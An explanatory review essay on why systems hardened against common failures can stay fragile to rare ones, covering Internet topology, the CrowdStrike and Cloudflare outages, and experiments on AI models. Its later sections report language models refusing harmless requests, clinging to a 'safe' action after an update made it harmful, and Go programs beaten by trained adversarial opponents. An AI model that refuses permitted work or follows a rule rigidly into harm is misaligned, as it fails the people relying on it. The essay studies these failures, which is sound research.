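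Researchers in this debate have focused less on thin protection in the strict sense of the PLR model, where guarding against common events uses up resources needed for rare ones. This would happen if crews were busy with small fires when a large one broke out. Kreider and colleagues' simulation leaves out such shortages, so it may overestimate how well suppression works when many fires burn at once.

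Letting mild fires burn where it is safe, after years of suppressing them, could help separate these effects. Selection would weaken at once, making the average fire less severe, but that alone would leave the worst fires as bad as before. If stored fuel was also to blame, the worst fires should become milder too, but only over the following years and mainly where the mild fires had burned. Crews would also have fewer small fires to fight and could turn to the large ones, and any benefit from that should appear in the first bad season.

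## Case studies of networks, from the Internet to the world economy

The largest failures of computer networks are too few for statistical analysis, but engineers know how the networks work, and operators often publish step-by-step accounts of what went wrong. These accounts make it possible to check whether a safeguard caused a particular failure. By contrast, fires and blackouts have long records of event sizes but often little detail about how each event unfolded.

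### Does the Internet depend on hubs?

The best-known claim that the Internet is robust yet fragile comes from Albert, Jeong and Barabási's *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They compared two kinds of network. In one, links connect nodes at random, so most nodes have close to the average number of links. In the other, which they call scale-free, each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links. The number of links per node then follows a power law, with a few hubs and many nodes with few links.

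"Error and attack tolerance of complex networks" (2000) removed nodes from model networks, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average shortest path between the remaining nodes. It did the same with a map of the Internet and a sample of the World Wide Web.

| Network | Path length after random losses | Path length after loss of the most-linked nodes | Share of the most-linked nodes whose loss breaks up the network |
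|---|---|---|---|
| Random links (10,000 nodes) | Grows steadily | About the same as after random losses | 28% |
| Scale-free model (10,000 nodes) | Unchanged with 5% gone | Doubled with 5% gone | 18% |
| Internet map (6,209 nodes) | Unchanged with 2.5% gone | More than tripled with 2.5% gone | 3% |
| Web sample (325,729 pages) | Nearly constant after a slight rise | Grows | 6.7% |

A node picked at random from a scale-free network is almost certainly a minor one with few paths running through it, but an attacker with a map can pick the hubs. On the Internet map, removing about 155 hubs more than triples the average path length, and removing about 190 breaks the network into pieces. Typically, only about 0.3 per cent of Internet routers, the machines that pass data from one link to the next, were out of order at any one time. Albert and colleagues concluded that the same uneven wiring explains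 why global outages are rare and why a deliberate attack could be so damaging. A later review, Albert and Barabási's *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* (2002), gives a much higher tolerance for random losses, up to 60 per cent of the nodes.

### Four networks with the same links per node

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, object that a power law in the number of links per router does not determine where the hubs are. A router with many links could be at the centre of the network, where most traffic has to pass through it, or at the edge, where it connects many home users to the rest of the network.

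To show how much this matters, they drew four toy networks with the same list of link counts per node and compared them by a measure called *S*. To calculate it, they multiplied the numbers of links at the two ends of each link, added up the results, and divided by the largest total possible for that list. A link between two nodes with ten links each adds 100 to the total, while a link between one of them and a user with a single connection adds only 10, so *S* is high when hubs connect to other hubs. *S* also indicates how likely a random process is to produce the network.

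| Toy network | Layout | *S* | Most traffic it can carry (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFnet | Hubs joined to one another at the centre | 1.0 | 4.89 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| RNDnet | Typical result of growth that favours well-linked nodes | 0.61 | Low, like SFnet |
| BADnet | A poor design built around a chain of routers | 0.33 | Low |
| HOTnet | A simplified real network, with hubs at the edge | 0.34 | 5.76 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

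The last column assumes that the traffic between any two users is proportional to the product of their demands. Doyle and colleagues scaled up all the traffic together until some router reached its capacity. In SFnet, the central hubs fill up first, while the other routers are still mostly idle. HOTnet carries almost 120 times as much traffic as SFnet, with the same number of links at each node.

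Engineers have two reasons to avoid a central hub. A router can process only so much data per second, so it can have a few fast links or many slow ones, but not many fast ones. Long cables are also expensive, so it is cheaper to combine the traffic of many users near their homes and send it over a few long, fast links. For both reasons, the routers with many links tend to be at the edge of the network. For example, the core of Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, was a sparse mesh of routers in 11 cities, joined by links of 10 gigabits per second, with no hubs.

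Doyle and colleagues then removed routers from the toy networks, always choosing the one whose loss did the most damage, and rerouted the traffic. SFnet collapsed, as the hub theory predicts. HOTnet lost capacity gradually, and even after heavy damage it carried more traffic than the intact SFnet. They also swapped the ends of randomly chosen links without changing the number of links at each node. A few swaps ruined HOTnet's performance but barely improved SFnet's. Carlson and Doyle proposed this sensitivity to rearrangement as a sign of highly optimized tolerance (HOT), though HOTnet's design is sensible rather than strictly optimal.

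For routers, the reply is convincing. Abilene's exact layout is public, and Doyle and colleagues report that regional academic networks and commercial providers look similar, though commercial providers keep the details secret. But Albert and colleagues had tested a different map, in which each of the 6,209 nodes is an autonomous system, a network that one organization runs, often with routers in many cities. That map may well have hubs, but deleting one means that every router the organization owns stops at the same moment. This would be very hard to achieve by attacking equipment, but a fault in software that all the machines share could cause it much more easily.

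### Parts that fail while still running

Doyle and colleagues argue that the Internet's real fragility lies in its protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data. The protocols tolerate the loss of any component. When a router stops working, whether through accident or attack, its neighbours detect this and reroute traffic. Doyle and colleagues call this kind of failure "failing off", and the Internet handles it very well.

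The Internet is far worse at handling components that "fail on", which means they keep taking part but do the wrong thing. A router that announces routes it does not have will attract traffic and lose it, because other routers accept the announcement. Worms, spam and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with requests, also depend on the network delivering whatever anyone sends. The simulations of toy networks don't model any of this, so the claim is based on engineers' knowledge of the protocols and on familiar attacks.

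Biologists have described similar weaknesses in cells. In Csete and Doyle's account, metabolism has the shape of a bow tie. Many kinds of food enter on one side, many products leave on the other, and a small set of shared molecules and reactions, including ATP, connects them. This lets a cell switch between foods quickly, but it also makes the cell vulnerable to viruses, which need little machinery of their own because they use the cell's shared equipment to copy their genes and make their proteins.

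Albert and Barabási's review also describes a test that removed molecules from metabolic networks. Deleting up to 8 per cent of the molecules at random did not lengthen the average path between the rest, but deleting the best-connected 8 per cent made it six times as long. Doyle and colleagues reply that such results conflict with the real chemistry of cells. Removing a cell's ATP would kill it, but a virus benefits more from leaving the ATP in place.

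The immune system shows more clearly than metabolism how a protection can become a weakness. A virus that hijacks metabolism exploits shared machinery that exists for flexibility and economy, not strictly for protection. *Robustness trade-offs and host-microbial symbiosis in the immune system* (2006), by Hiroaki Kitano and Kanae Oda, argues that the immune system has its own bow-tie structure, with trade-offs between robustness and fragility. HIV infects helper T cells, which coordinate the defence against many other infections. Drugs that suppress the immune system come close to an experimental test of the trade-off. They relieve autoimmune disease but leave patients more open to infection, so the protection and the harm come from the same cells.

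### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Falcon, a CrowdStrike program that protects computers by watching for signs of attack, caused one of the most disruptive outages on record. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the Windows version works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because it can see more and block attacks directly from there. It starts early so that malware cannot start first. CrowdStrike also sends it small files describing new methods of attack, so that customers don't have to wait for a new version of the program.

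In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which programs communicate. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every test and every file sent to customers had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st place, so the program never tried to read a 21st input.

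CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released a new file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The file required a specific value in the 21st place. The software that checks such files also expected 21 inputs and approved it. Falcon then tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and because Falcon runs in the kernel, its failure crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

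This is fragility in the narrow sense, a very large loss from one missing value. The failure also came through the part meant to protect the system. Any program can contain such a coding mistake, but Falcon could turn it into millions of crashes because it had deep access, started early and received updates quickly, all of which it needed for its job. Thin protection also contributed, since CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 fixed cases that represented ordinary use and left out the unusual one. The mismatch had existed since February, but it had not become more dangerous over time.

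CrowdStrike had not released these files in stages. If it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, and caught the fault there, only about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since introduced staged releases and lets customers decide when to accept new files. However, machines in the later stages wait longer for protection against a new attack.

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 began in a defence against bots. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and shields them from attack. Its account of the outage, Cloudflare (2025), describes a machine-learning model that scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file of features, the traits it uses to score requests. Attackers change their tactics quickly, so a database produces a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its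 network.

That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions as part of work on security and reliability. The query that builds the file then began to return duplicate entries, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The software accepted at most 200, a limit that was also a safeguard, meant to keep any one module from using too much memory. When the file exceeded the limit, the software crashed, and websites behind Cloudflare returned error pages. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later.

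At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence. Engineers suspected an attack and lost time on that theory. Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which "failed on", meaning that it kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had chosen to block bots then turned away many real visitors.

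ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, found that the errors came from servers that could not process requests, not from broken connections. A map of the Internet's links would have looked normal throughout. The outage was close to the case Albert and colleagues had imagined, the sudden loss of a very important node, but it would not have shown up in their measure, the path length between nodes.

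### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of outages a year later raised the suspicion that hurried security work was itself becoming a danger. In the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe organizations racing to patch flaws that AI tools have uncovered, and glitches that result from the patches. However, they tie only one of the outages they name to such a patch.

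| Organization | Reported cause | Did a safeguard cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patches for the programming language PHP | Yes, according to officials |
| Microsoft | Hidden defect in Windows that appeared under heavy load | Perhaps in part |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Accounts differ | No sign of it |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | No sign of it |
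| Apple | Internal update | No sign of it |
| Marriott | Unspecified technical issue | No sign of it |

The NSA said only that an internal network for classified messages went offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to PHP, saying that some systems had failed to come back up after patching. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of disruption. The Associated Press reported that AI had helped find sweeping flaws in PHP, but Matishak wrote in an earlier article, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw behind this patch. It is also unclear that anyone rushed, if the maintenance was as routine as the agency said.

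Microsoft (2026) blames the outage on a defect in the Windows configuration of the servers that connect users to its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers would normally have coped with this combination, but the defect made them stop responding under the load. The service then automatically redistributed traffic. Redistribution keeps users connected when a few servers fail for unrelated reasons, but when the remaining servers share the defect, it adds to the load that triggers it, much as each tripped relay in the Iberian blackout raised the voltage for the others. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that a Microsoft executive called it a "cascading failure". The Associated Press adds that the defect came from a network fix that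 Microsoft had begun to install over the summer. Microsoft did not say what the fix was for, so it is unclear whether it was a safeguard.

Three explanations circulated for the FAA failure, which stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. The transportation secretary blamed a router that failed during routine maintenance (quoted in Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). The FAA attributed the stop to a flood of data from two sites (Halldale, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*). Sources told CBS News that an update made the network reboot and crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*). These could all be parts of one chain of events, but none involves a protective measure.

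Most of the cluster is therefore evidence that changes to large systems are risky, whatever their purpose. In the same weeks, attackers broke into an unclassified system at the CIA. Unlike the outages, this was a cyberattack, the kind of threat organizations install patches to prevent.

### The fragile world hypothesis

*The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) extends the argument from single networks to civilization. It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Manheim suggests that a civilization could also collapse without drawing a black ball, because harmless technologies come to depend on one another. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the fragility this creates will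 grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

The basic mechanism is simple. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *F*<sub>i</sub>, the whole system fails with probability

1 − (1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *F*<sub>N</sub>)

A system that needs all 20 of its parts to work has an 18 per cent chance of failing in a year if each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing. With 100 parts, the system's chance is 63 per cent. Giving every part an independent backup cuts that to about 1 per cent, but if one failure in ten comes from a fault that the backup shares, it rises to about 10 per cent. Manheim worries mainly about such shared faults. He notes that extra copies of the same software typically add no protection because they contain the same bugs.

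The world economy has hidden dependencies of this kind. Carmakers had bought metallic paint from several suppliers to protect themselves. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, they learned that all those suppliers bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Manheim cites research which found that, for consumer goods, health care and manufacturing companies, 12 to 13 per cent of direct suppliers relied on the same supplier one step further back. He expects companies to spend too little on preventing such failures, because a company can lose no more than its own existence, while its collapse may also harm everyone who depends on it.

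He adds three conditions for complete collapse. Complex systems must have no simpler system to fall back on. Failures must be rare enough for societies to build systems far more complex than they can maintain. And the failures must either set one another off or share a cause.

Building on the condition about rare failures, he argues that companies' moderate spending on reliability makes failures less frequent without eliminating them. In the longer intervals between failures, companies add more connections and discard older equipment and skills, so the next failure strikes a larger and more tightly connected system. This is a version of stored-up load in which complexity accumulates instead of fuel. Like the power grid simulations in which preventing small blackouts led to larger ones, the argument assumes that people strengthen a system only after it fails, but societies can also look for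 hidden dependencies beforehand.

Manheim calls his premises assumptions and says which findings would refute them. The hypothesis fails if new technologies in every critical field start to favour robustness, if resources become so plentiful that robustness takes only a small share of them, or if hidden weaknesses become easy to find. AI tools that find software flaws are relevant to the last condition, though the NSA outage shows that repairs also carry risks.

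Manheim also accepts that computer networks are not fragile in this way, because engineers designed them to tolerate failures. Doyle and colleagues agree, but this weakens the idea that complexity leads to fragility by default. More connections also do not always mean larger cascades. In the linked sandpiles of Brummitt and colleagues, a moderate number of links made large cascades within each network rarer. Manheim also treats living systems as naturally resilient because many species can do the same job, whereas Doyle and colleagues see the same trade-offs in biology as in engineering.

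The hypothesis is also hard to test because it has a long time horizon. A civilization with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of collapse each year would have a 63 per cent chance of collapsing within a thousand years, even if it never became more fragile. Manheim argues instead that the yearly risk rises, and he offers plausible reasons and examples but no measurements. *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes a weaker version in which collapse is not inevitable but deserves as much concern as extinction, partly because rebuilding technology could be extremely hard. It also connects the idea to work on "global polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become entangled and do more harm to humanity's prospects.

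### Cases chosen after the event

People study outages like CrowdStrike's because they were enormous, which can lead them to overestimate how dangerous safeguards are. Cloudflare's database produces a bot-defence file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. Almost none attract notice, and Cloudflare calls the 2025 outage its worst since 2019. Incident reports also omit the attacks that the same software stopped.

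Modern systems also contain so many safeguards that an investigator can usually find one near any failure. If a third of the changes operators make concern security, a third of serious outages should begin with a security change even if such changes are no riskier than others. Several cases in which a safeguard led to a failure are therefore not enough to show that safeguards are unusually dangerous. Showing that would require comparing the failure rate per change for security updates with the rate for ordinary ones, and operators seldom publish either.

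A good case study can still establish what happened in one event. Without Falcon, the 8.5 million machines would not have crashed that morning, and CrowdStrike's account traces every step from the missing value to the crash. This is stronger evidence about causes than any fit between a power law and a list of fire sizes. But the operators who write these accounts have an interest in presenting an outage as a chain of mistakes they have since fixed, and less interest in asking whether their whole approach makes such outages likely.

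To find out whether rapid protection is worth its risks, researchers would have to select similar organizations before anything went wrong, some that install updates immediately and some that delay them, and compare their total losses from attacks and faulty updates. CrowdStrike's customers can now choose between immediate and delayed updates, which could provide the data. The comparison would take many years, because one rare disaster could outweigh all the other losses, and it would have to account for the possibility that customers who delay updates are also more careful in other ways.

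## Experiments on AI models hardened against known failures

Researchers can train two copies of an AI model, harden only one of them against a known kind of failure, and give both the same inputs. A similar experiment on the Internet would require building a second Internet without safeguards and checking whether it fails less often, which nobody can do.

### Turning the theory into an experiment

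In the optimized forest, a designer places firebreaks where sparks fall most often. For an AI model, the sparks correspond to kinds of input, some of which arrive thousands of times a day and others hardly ever. The loss is the harm a wrong response does. The resources are training examples, engineers' time and the model's capacity, which depends mainly on its number of weights (the numbers adjusted during training). If highly optimized tolerance (HOT) applies, developers who devote these resources to the failures they see most often will leave the model with little protection against rare ones.

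Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them of a rare kind. It fails on 495 of the common requests and 10 of the rare ones. Hardening then cuts the common failures to 99. If each common failure does one unit of damage, the result depends on what happens to the rare failures:

| Effect of hardening on the rare weakness | Rare failures, before and after | Damage from each rare failure | Total damage, before and after |
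|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it in place | 10, 10 | 1 | 505, 109 |
| Makes it worse | 10, 30 | 1 | 505, 129 |
| Makes it worse, and it is also more harmful | 10, 30 | 50 | 995, 1,599 |

In the top row, the share of failures that involve rare requests rises from 2 to 9 per cent only because hardening removed most of the common failures. Kreider and colleagues measured the same selection effect in wildfires. This effect doesn't support the analogy with HOT, which requires hardening to make rare failures more common, as it does in the other two rows. In the bottom row, hardening does more harm than good. An experimenter who tests only the hardened model cannot tell whether hardening caused a weakness or failed to remove it.

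The analogy may also be wrong. In the PLR model, protection against one event doesn't protect against any other, but an AI model uses many of the same weights for every input, so training against one failure may also protect against others. Capacity isn't fixed either, since developers can train larger models. Existing models also often have capacity to spare. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites research showing that engineers can remove 30 to 50 per cent of a language model's weights without retraining it.

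But a trade-off can also arise without any shortage. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that a model cannot both refuse a request and fulfil it. If two kinds of request look alike to the model, training it to refuse one will tend to make it refuse the other, unless further examples train it to distinguish them.

### Image classifiers

The early evidence comes from programs that classify photographs. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared an ordinary classifier with two hardened ones. One was trained on images with random speckle added, and the other on images altered slightly to mislead the classifier, a method called adversarial training. Both handled noise and many kinds of blur better than the ordinary classifier, but handled fog and changes in contrast worse. In an earlier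 test that Yin and colleagues cite, adversarial training worsened an existing weakness, cutting accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent.

Their explanation involves spatial frequency, which is low for broad patterns of light and dark and high for fine detail. Speckle mostly disturbs fine detail, so a classifier trained on speckled images learns to ignore detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb. To check this, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed strength at chosen frequencies. At the lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier made less than half as many errors as the hardened ones, but at high frequencies the hardened ones did far better. Removing fine detail from the images before classification also improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and contrast changes.

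This looks like the waterbed effect in control engineering, but no theorem requires the gains and losses to balance, and frequency does not fully explain them. Yin and colleagues also trained a classifier on random noise with the same mixture of frequencies as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency noise but worse at recognizing objects in fog. In the thickest fog its accuracy was 46 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the ordinary classifier, and even in the thinnest its accuracy was about five points lower.

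Training with AutoAugment, by contrast, made a classifier more robust to nearly every distortion in the test, and it did best overall of the six classifiers that Yin and colleagues compared. AutoAugment is a varied set of image transformations that its developers had chosen to raise accuracy on ordinary photographs, not to protect against any particular distortion. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) likewise contrasts targeted training, which improves one kind of robustness but weakens another, with mixtures of varied distortions, which raise robustness overall. Its own mixture covers the whole range of frequencies and made a classifier much less sensitive to noise at all of them.

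The trade-off in these studies therefore depends on how narrow the hardening is. In terms of the PLR model, varied training is more like making each unit of resource prevent more loss than like moving a fixed supply of resources from one risk to another.

Deliberate attacks may be harder to cover all at once. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Tramèr and Boneh found a trade-off between robustness to different kinds of small pixel changes and to spatial changes such as rotation when they studied classifiers that must resist several kinds of attack in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) offers a way to train one classifier against several kinds of attack at once. It also notes that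 Tramèr and Boneh do not mention repeating their attacks from several random starting points, so some of their scores may be too high.

The FAR.AI essay also reports that one defence lowered a classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs of faces from 99.4 to 94 per cent. This loss is a trade-off for robustness, like the yield that a COLD design gives up, and not a new fragility. The essay adds that greater capability often improves robustness. For example, pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large general collection of data, makes image classifiers harder to attack.

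### Go-playing programs

KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo by steering games into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although it was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

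KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from such positions. This gradually made KataGo immune to the original opponent while preserving its strength in normal games. But when Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further, it won again. They concluded that a little retraining protects well against a fixed attacker but not against one that adapts.

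The developers later added more positions, until these made up a few tenths of a per cent of practice games. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) found that the resulting networks defended well against the original attack but lost to newly trained opponents. One such opponent beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91 per cent of games by exploiting a different weakness. This attack was less effective than the earlier kind when KataGo searched more deeply before each move.

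The old KataGo network may already have had the weakness that the new opponent exploited, so the retrained network's defeat does not show that retraining created it. Testing this would require playing the new opponent against both networks and training a fresh opponent against each with the same amount of computing power. If the weakness existed before retraining, it is not evidence for HOT. A shortage of resources also seems an unlikely cause, because the defence used less than 1% of the practice games.

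Hardening may have helped more broadly, since Wang and colleagues needed more computing power for each gain in their win rate against the retrained network than against the original. They thought that with much more retraining, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing power to be practical.

### Examples that taught a model to contradict

Of three 2026 studies on how language models fail, only *Chunky Post-Training* compares versions of a model with and without the relevant hardening. Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which has published its training data. The data include about 11,000 examples that teach the model to challenge false premises instead of agreeing with the user. In about 250 of these, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response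 rejects the premise.

Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had. Murray and colleagues then trained versions of the model with different numbers of false claims and of true claims with proper answers. Versions trained on fewer false claims, or more true ones, rejected fewer true claims. Leaving out the whole set of 11,000 examples also made the model contradict less in general.

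This is good evidence that hardening made another failure worse, but that failure is not especially harmful and was avoidable. Every version still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims, so fixing the side effect removed little of the protection.

The model applied a protective response in the wrong place, as the immune system does in autoimmune disease. Among the three routes to disaster, this is failure through the protective part, though on a small scale. Thin protection does not look like the cause, because the 250 examples were about 0.03 per cent of some 940,000, and learning to reject false claims did not use up anything the model needed for true ones.

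Narrow examples unrelated to protection can also have this effect. About 220 prompts taught Tülu 3 that Ai2 had made it, and it then sometimes said Ai2 had made other companies' models. Its training data also included data-extraction tasks that called for very short answers. When Murray and colleagues rewrote logic questions in the style of those tasks, Tülu 3 used 70 per cent fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answers, and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent. Another company's model, Qwen2, changed little. Hardening may therefore be risky mainly because developers often use narrow sets of examples.

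Murray and colleagues also ran an automated search for similar failures in leading models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 called 5 + 8 = 13 incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about accidentally locking a child in a room as a riddle, a mistake that could be far more serious in a real emergency than a wrong answer about Franklin.

The search found unjustified refusals easily in some models and hardly at all in others. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, all 75 of the final results were unjustified refusals, compared with 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures show how well the search worked, not how often users encounter such refusals. The search included no unhardened versions of these models, so it also cannot show what role hardening played. In most of the tests, the prompts still failed tens of per cent of the time on average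 after Murray and colleagues had rephrased them, so the failures did not depend only on the exact wording.

### Safe actions that become harmful

A more serious possibility is that a model learns a safe rule and follows it even when that causes harm. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) gives the example of a program that is writing heavily to a company's file server during a scheduled backup. The cautious choice is to record this and wait for a person to review it. Then a monitor shows that the program is overwriting thousands of files with what looks like encrypted data. Waiting is now dangerous, and the right choice is to stop the program at once.

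Choi and Kwon tested 12 language models on 351 safety dilemmas, each with an update that made the originally correct action harmful. When a model had answered correctly before the update, it stuck to the same action afterwards 32.4 per cent of the time on average. The average was 15.1 per cent on everyday commonsense questions with similar reversals, and every model did worse on the safety dilemmas.

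A good score on the original dilemmas was a poor predictor of how a model responded after the update. On dilemmas about dividing scarce resources, all 12 models chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time before the update. Afterwards, the share of responses that kept to the old action ranged from 13.7 per cent for Qwen3-32B to 90 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

The models often understood what had changed. Choi and Kwon took cases where three of the models had stuck to the old action and asked them to predict its result, and 85 per cent of the predictions were correct. In written explanations from 11 models, about three-quarters of the failures involved rejecting a whole class of action regardless of the circumstances.

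These results fit the idea that safety training creates rigid rules, but they do not establish it. All 12 models had already had safety training, so the study has no unhardened model for comparison. Safety dilemmas also differ from commonsense questions in other ways, such as how much is at stake. Choi and Kwon tried to control for this with 73 closely matched pairs of safety and ordinary scenarios. Across four models, the gap was still 11.9 percentage points, but two of the models produced most of it, and no human had checked the pairs. The large differences between models suggest that safety training need not make a model this rigid.

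Sticking to the old action may sometimes be sensible, because a model that abandoned a safe rule whenever a message announced new circumstances would be easy to deceive. When Choi and Kwon told seven models that the update was unverified, the average rate rose from 25.0 to 44.4 per cent. Calling the update verified lowered it slightly, to 22.5 per cent. So a model may be more rigid with true updates because it is more resistant to false ones, which would be a trade-off between two kinds of robustness. Better evidence about which updates are true would ease that trade-off. In 24 further scenarios where the new information came from sensors or monitors, models from six families rarely stuck to the harmful action.

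Telling the seven models to work out afresh which option was best also lowered the average rate, from 25.0 to 19.9 per cent, and every model improved. The instruction did not mention any particular dilemma, so it helped with all kinds, though most of the problem remained.

### Checks and repairs around the model

Developers can also harden a system by adding checks outside the model. It is easy to run a system with and without a check, and comparing the results is a direct way to learn whether the check causes failures of its own.

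Choi and Kwon used their 24 scenarios to test four automatic checks on proposed actions:

| What the check examines | Harmful actions caught after the update | Correct actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Action only: text patterns | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Action only: a trained safety classifier | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Action only: a language model with a fixed company policy | 0 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Action and current situation: a language model | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

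A check without information about the situation cannot identify the harmful actions, because waiting for review is usually safe. The first two checks still have this weakness. The fixed-policy check also blocked a quarter of the emergency actions that would have prevented harm, but it caught all six of the openly destructive actions that Choi and Kwon included for comparison. The perfect score in the last row is a best case, because that check received exactly the information that made the action harmful.

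A repair step can backfire in a similar way. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) made small changes, such as spelling mistakes, to the instructions from which six language models wrote computer code. They then had a language model repair the altered instructions before the code-writing models saw them. This helped a little with simple changes, but it could make results worse when the changes involved meaning. One plausible reason is that the repair step sometimes altered instructions that were still usable. Rabbi and colleagues also found that larger models were not reliably more robust, and in several cases were less so.

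### One correct answer or sixteen

An average score can hide rare failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it hides in current models, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. A model passes a group only if it gives 16 correct answers in a row, four for each variant.

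The best five of 18 models answered correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but passed only 85.8 per cent of the groups on average. The last column of the table shows the share of groups each model would pass if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Single tries correct | Groups passed | Groups passed if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
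| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models pass more groups than they would if their errors were independent, because the errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model gets wrong every time, and the rest from questions it gets wrong only sometimes. Different models often fail on the same variant. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on one variant. There were 78 wrong answers on that variant and 11 on the other three combined.

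Kelly and colleagues were not testing hardening, and they had no unhardened models for comparison. They also chose questions that some earlier model had answered wrongly. The gap between results on single and repeated tries therefore shows that rare failures remain in models with very good averages, but not that the good averages caused them.

Two of the smaller findings relate more closely to the theory. The first is that in 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail in a familiar puzzle and gave the usual answer. Weak protection against rare versions of a common question would produce such mistakes, but a model could also make them without any hardening. The second is that safety filters blocked 1.6 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's answers to these harmless questions. If every blocked answer had been correct, the model would have passed 67.4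 per cent of the groups instead of 63.0, so the filters account for at most 4.4 points of a 37-point shortfall.

The study also found that Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 per cent of the groups when it had more time to reason, up from 63.1 per cent. Its score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent in vision, where most of the remaining errors are. Extra reasoning is another case of protection that carries over, because it helped with many failures without being aimed at any one of them.

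### A few indispensable weights

A language model's weights provide an example of robust-yet-fragile behaviour. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed weights from Llama-7B, which has about seven billion of them. They measured the model's accuracy on several tests and its perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next word.

| Weights removed from Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
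|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 7.1 |
| 7,000 of the largest, except the "super weight" | 69.2% | 7.6 |
| The super weight alone | 35.1% | 764 |

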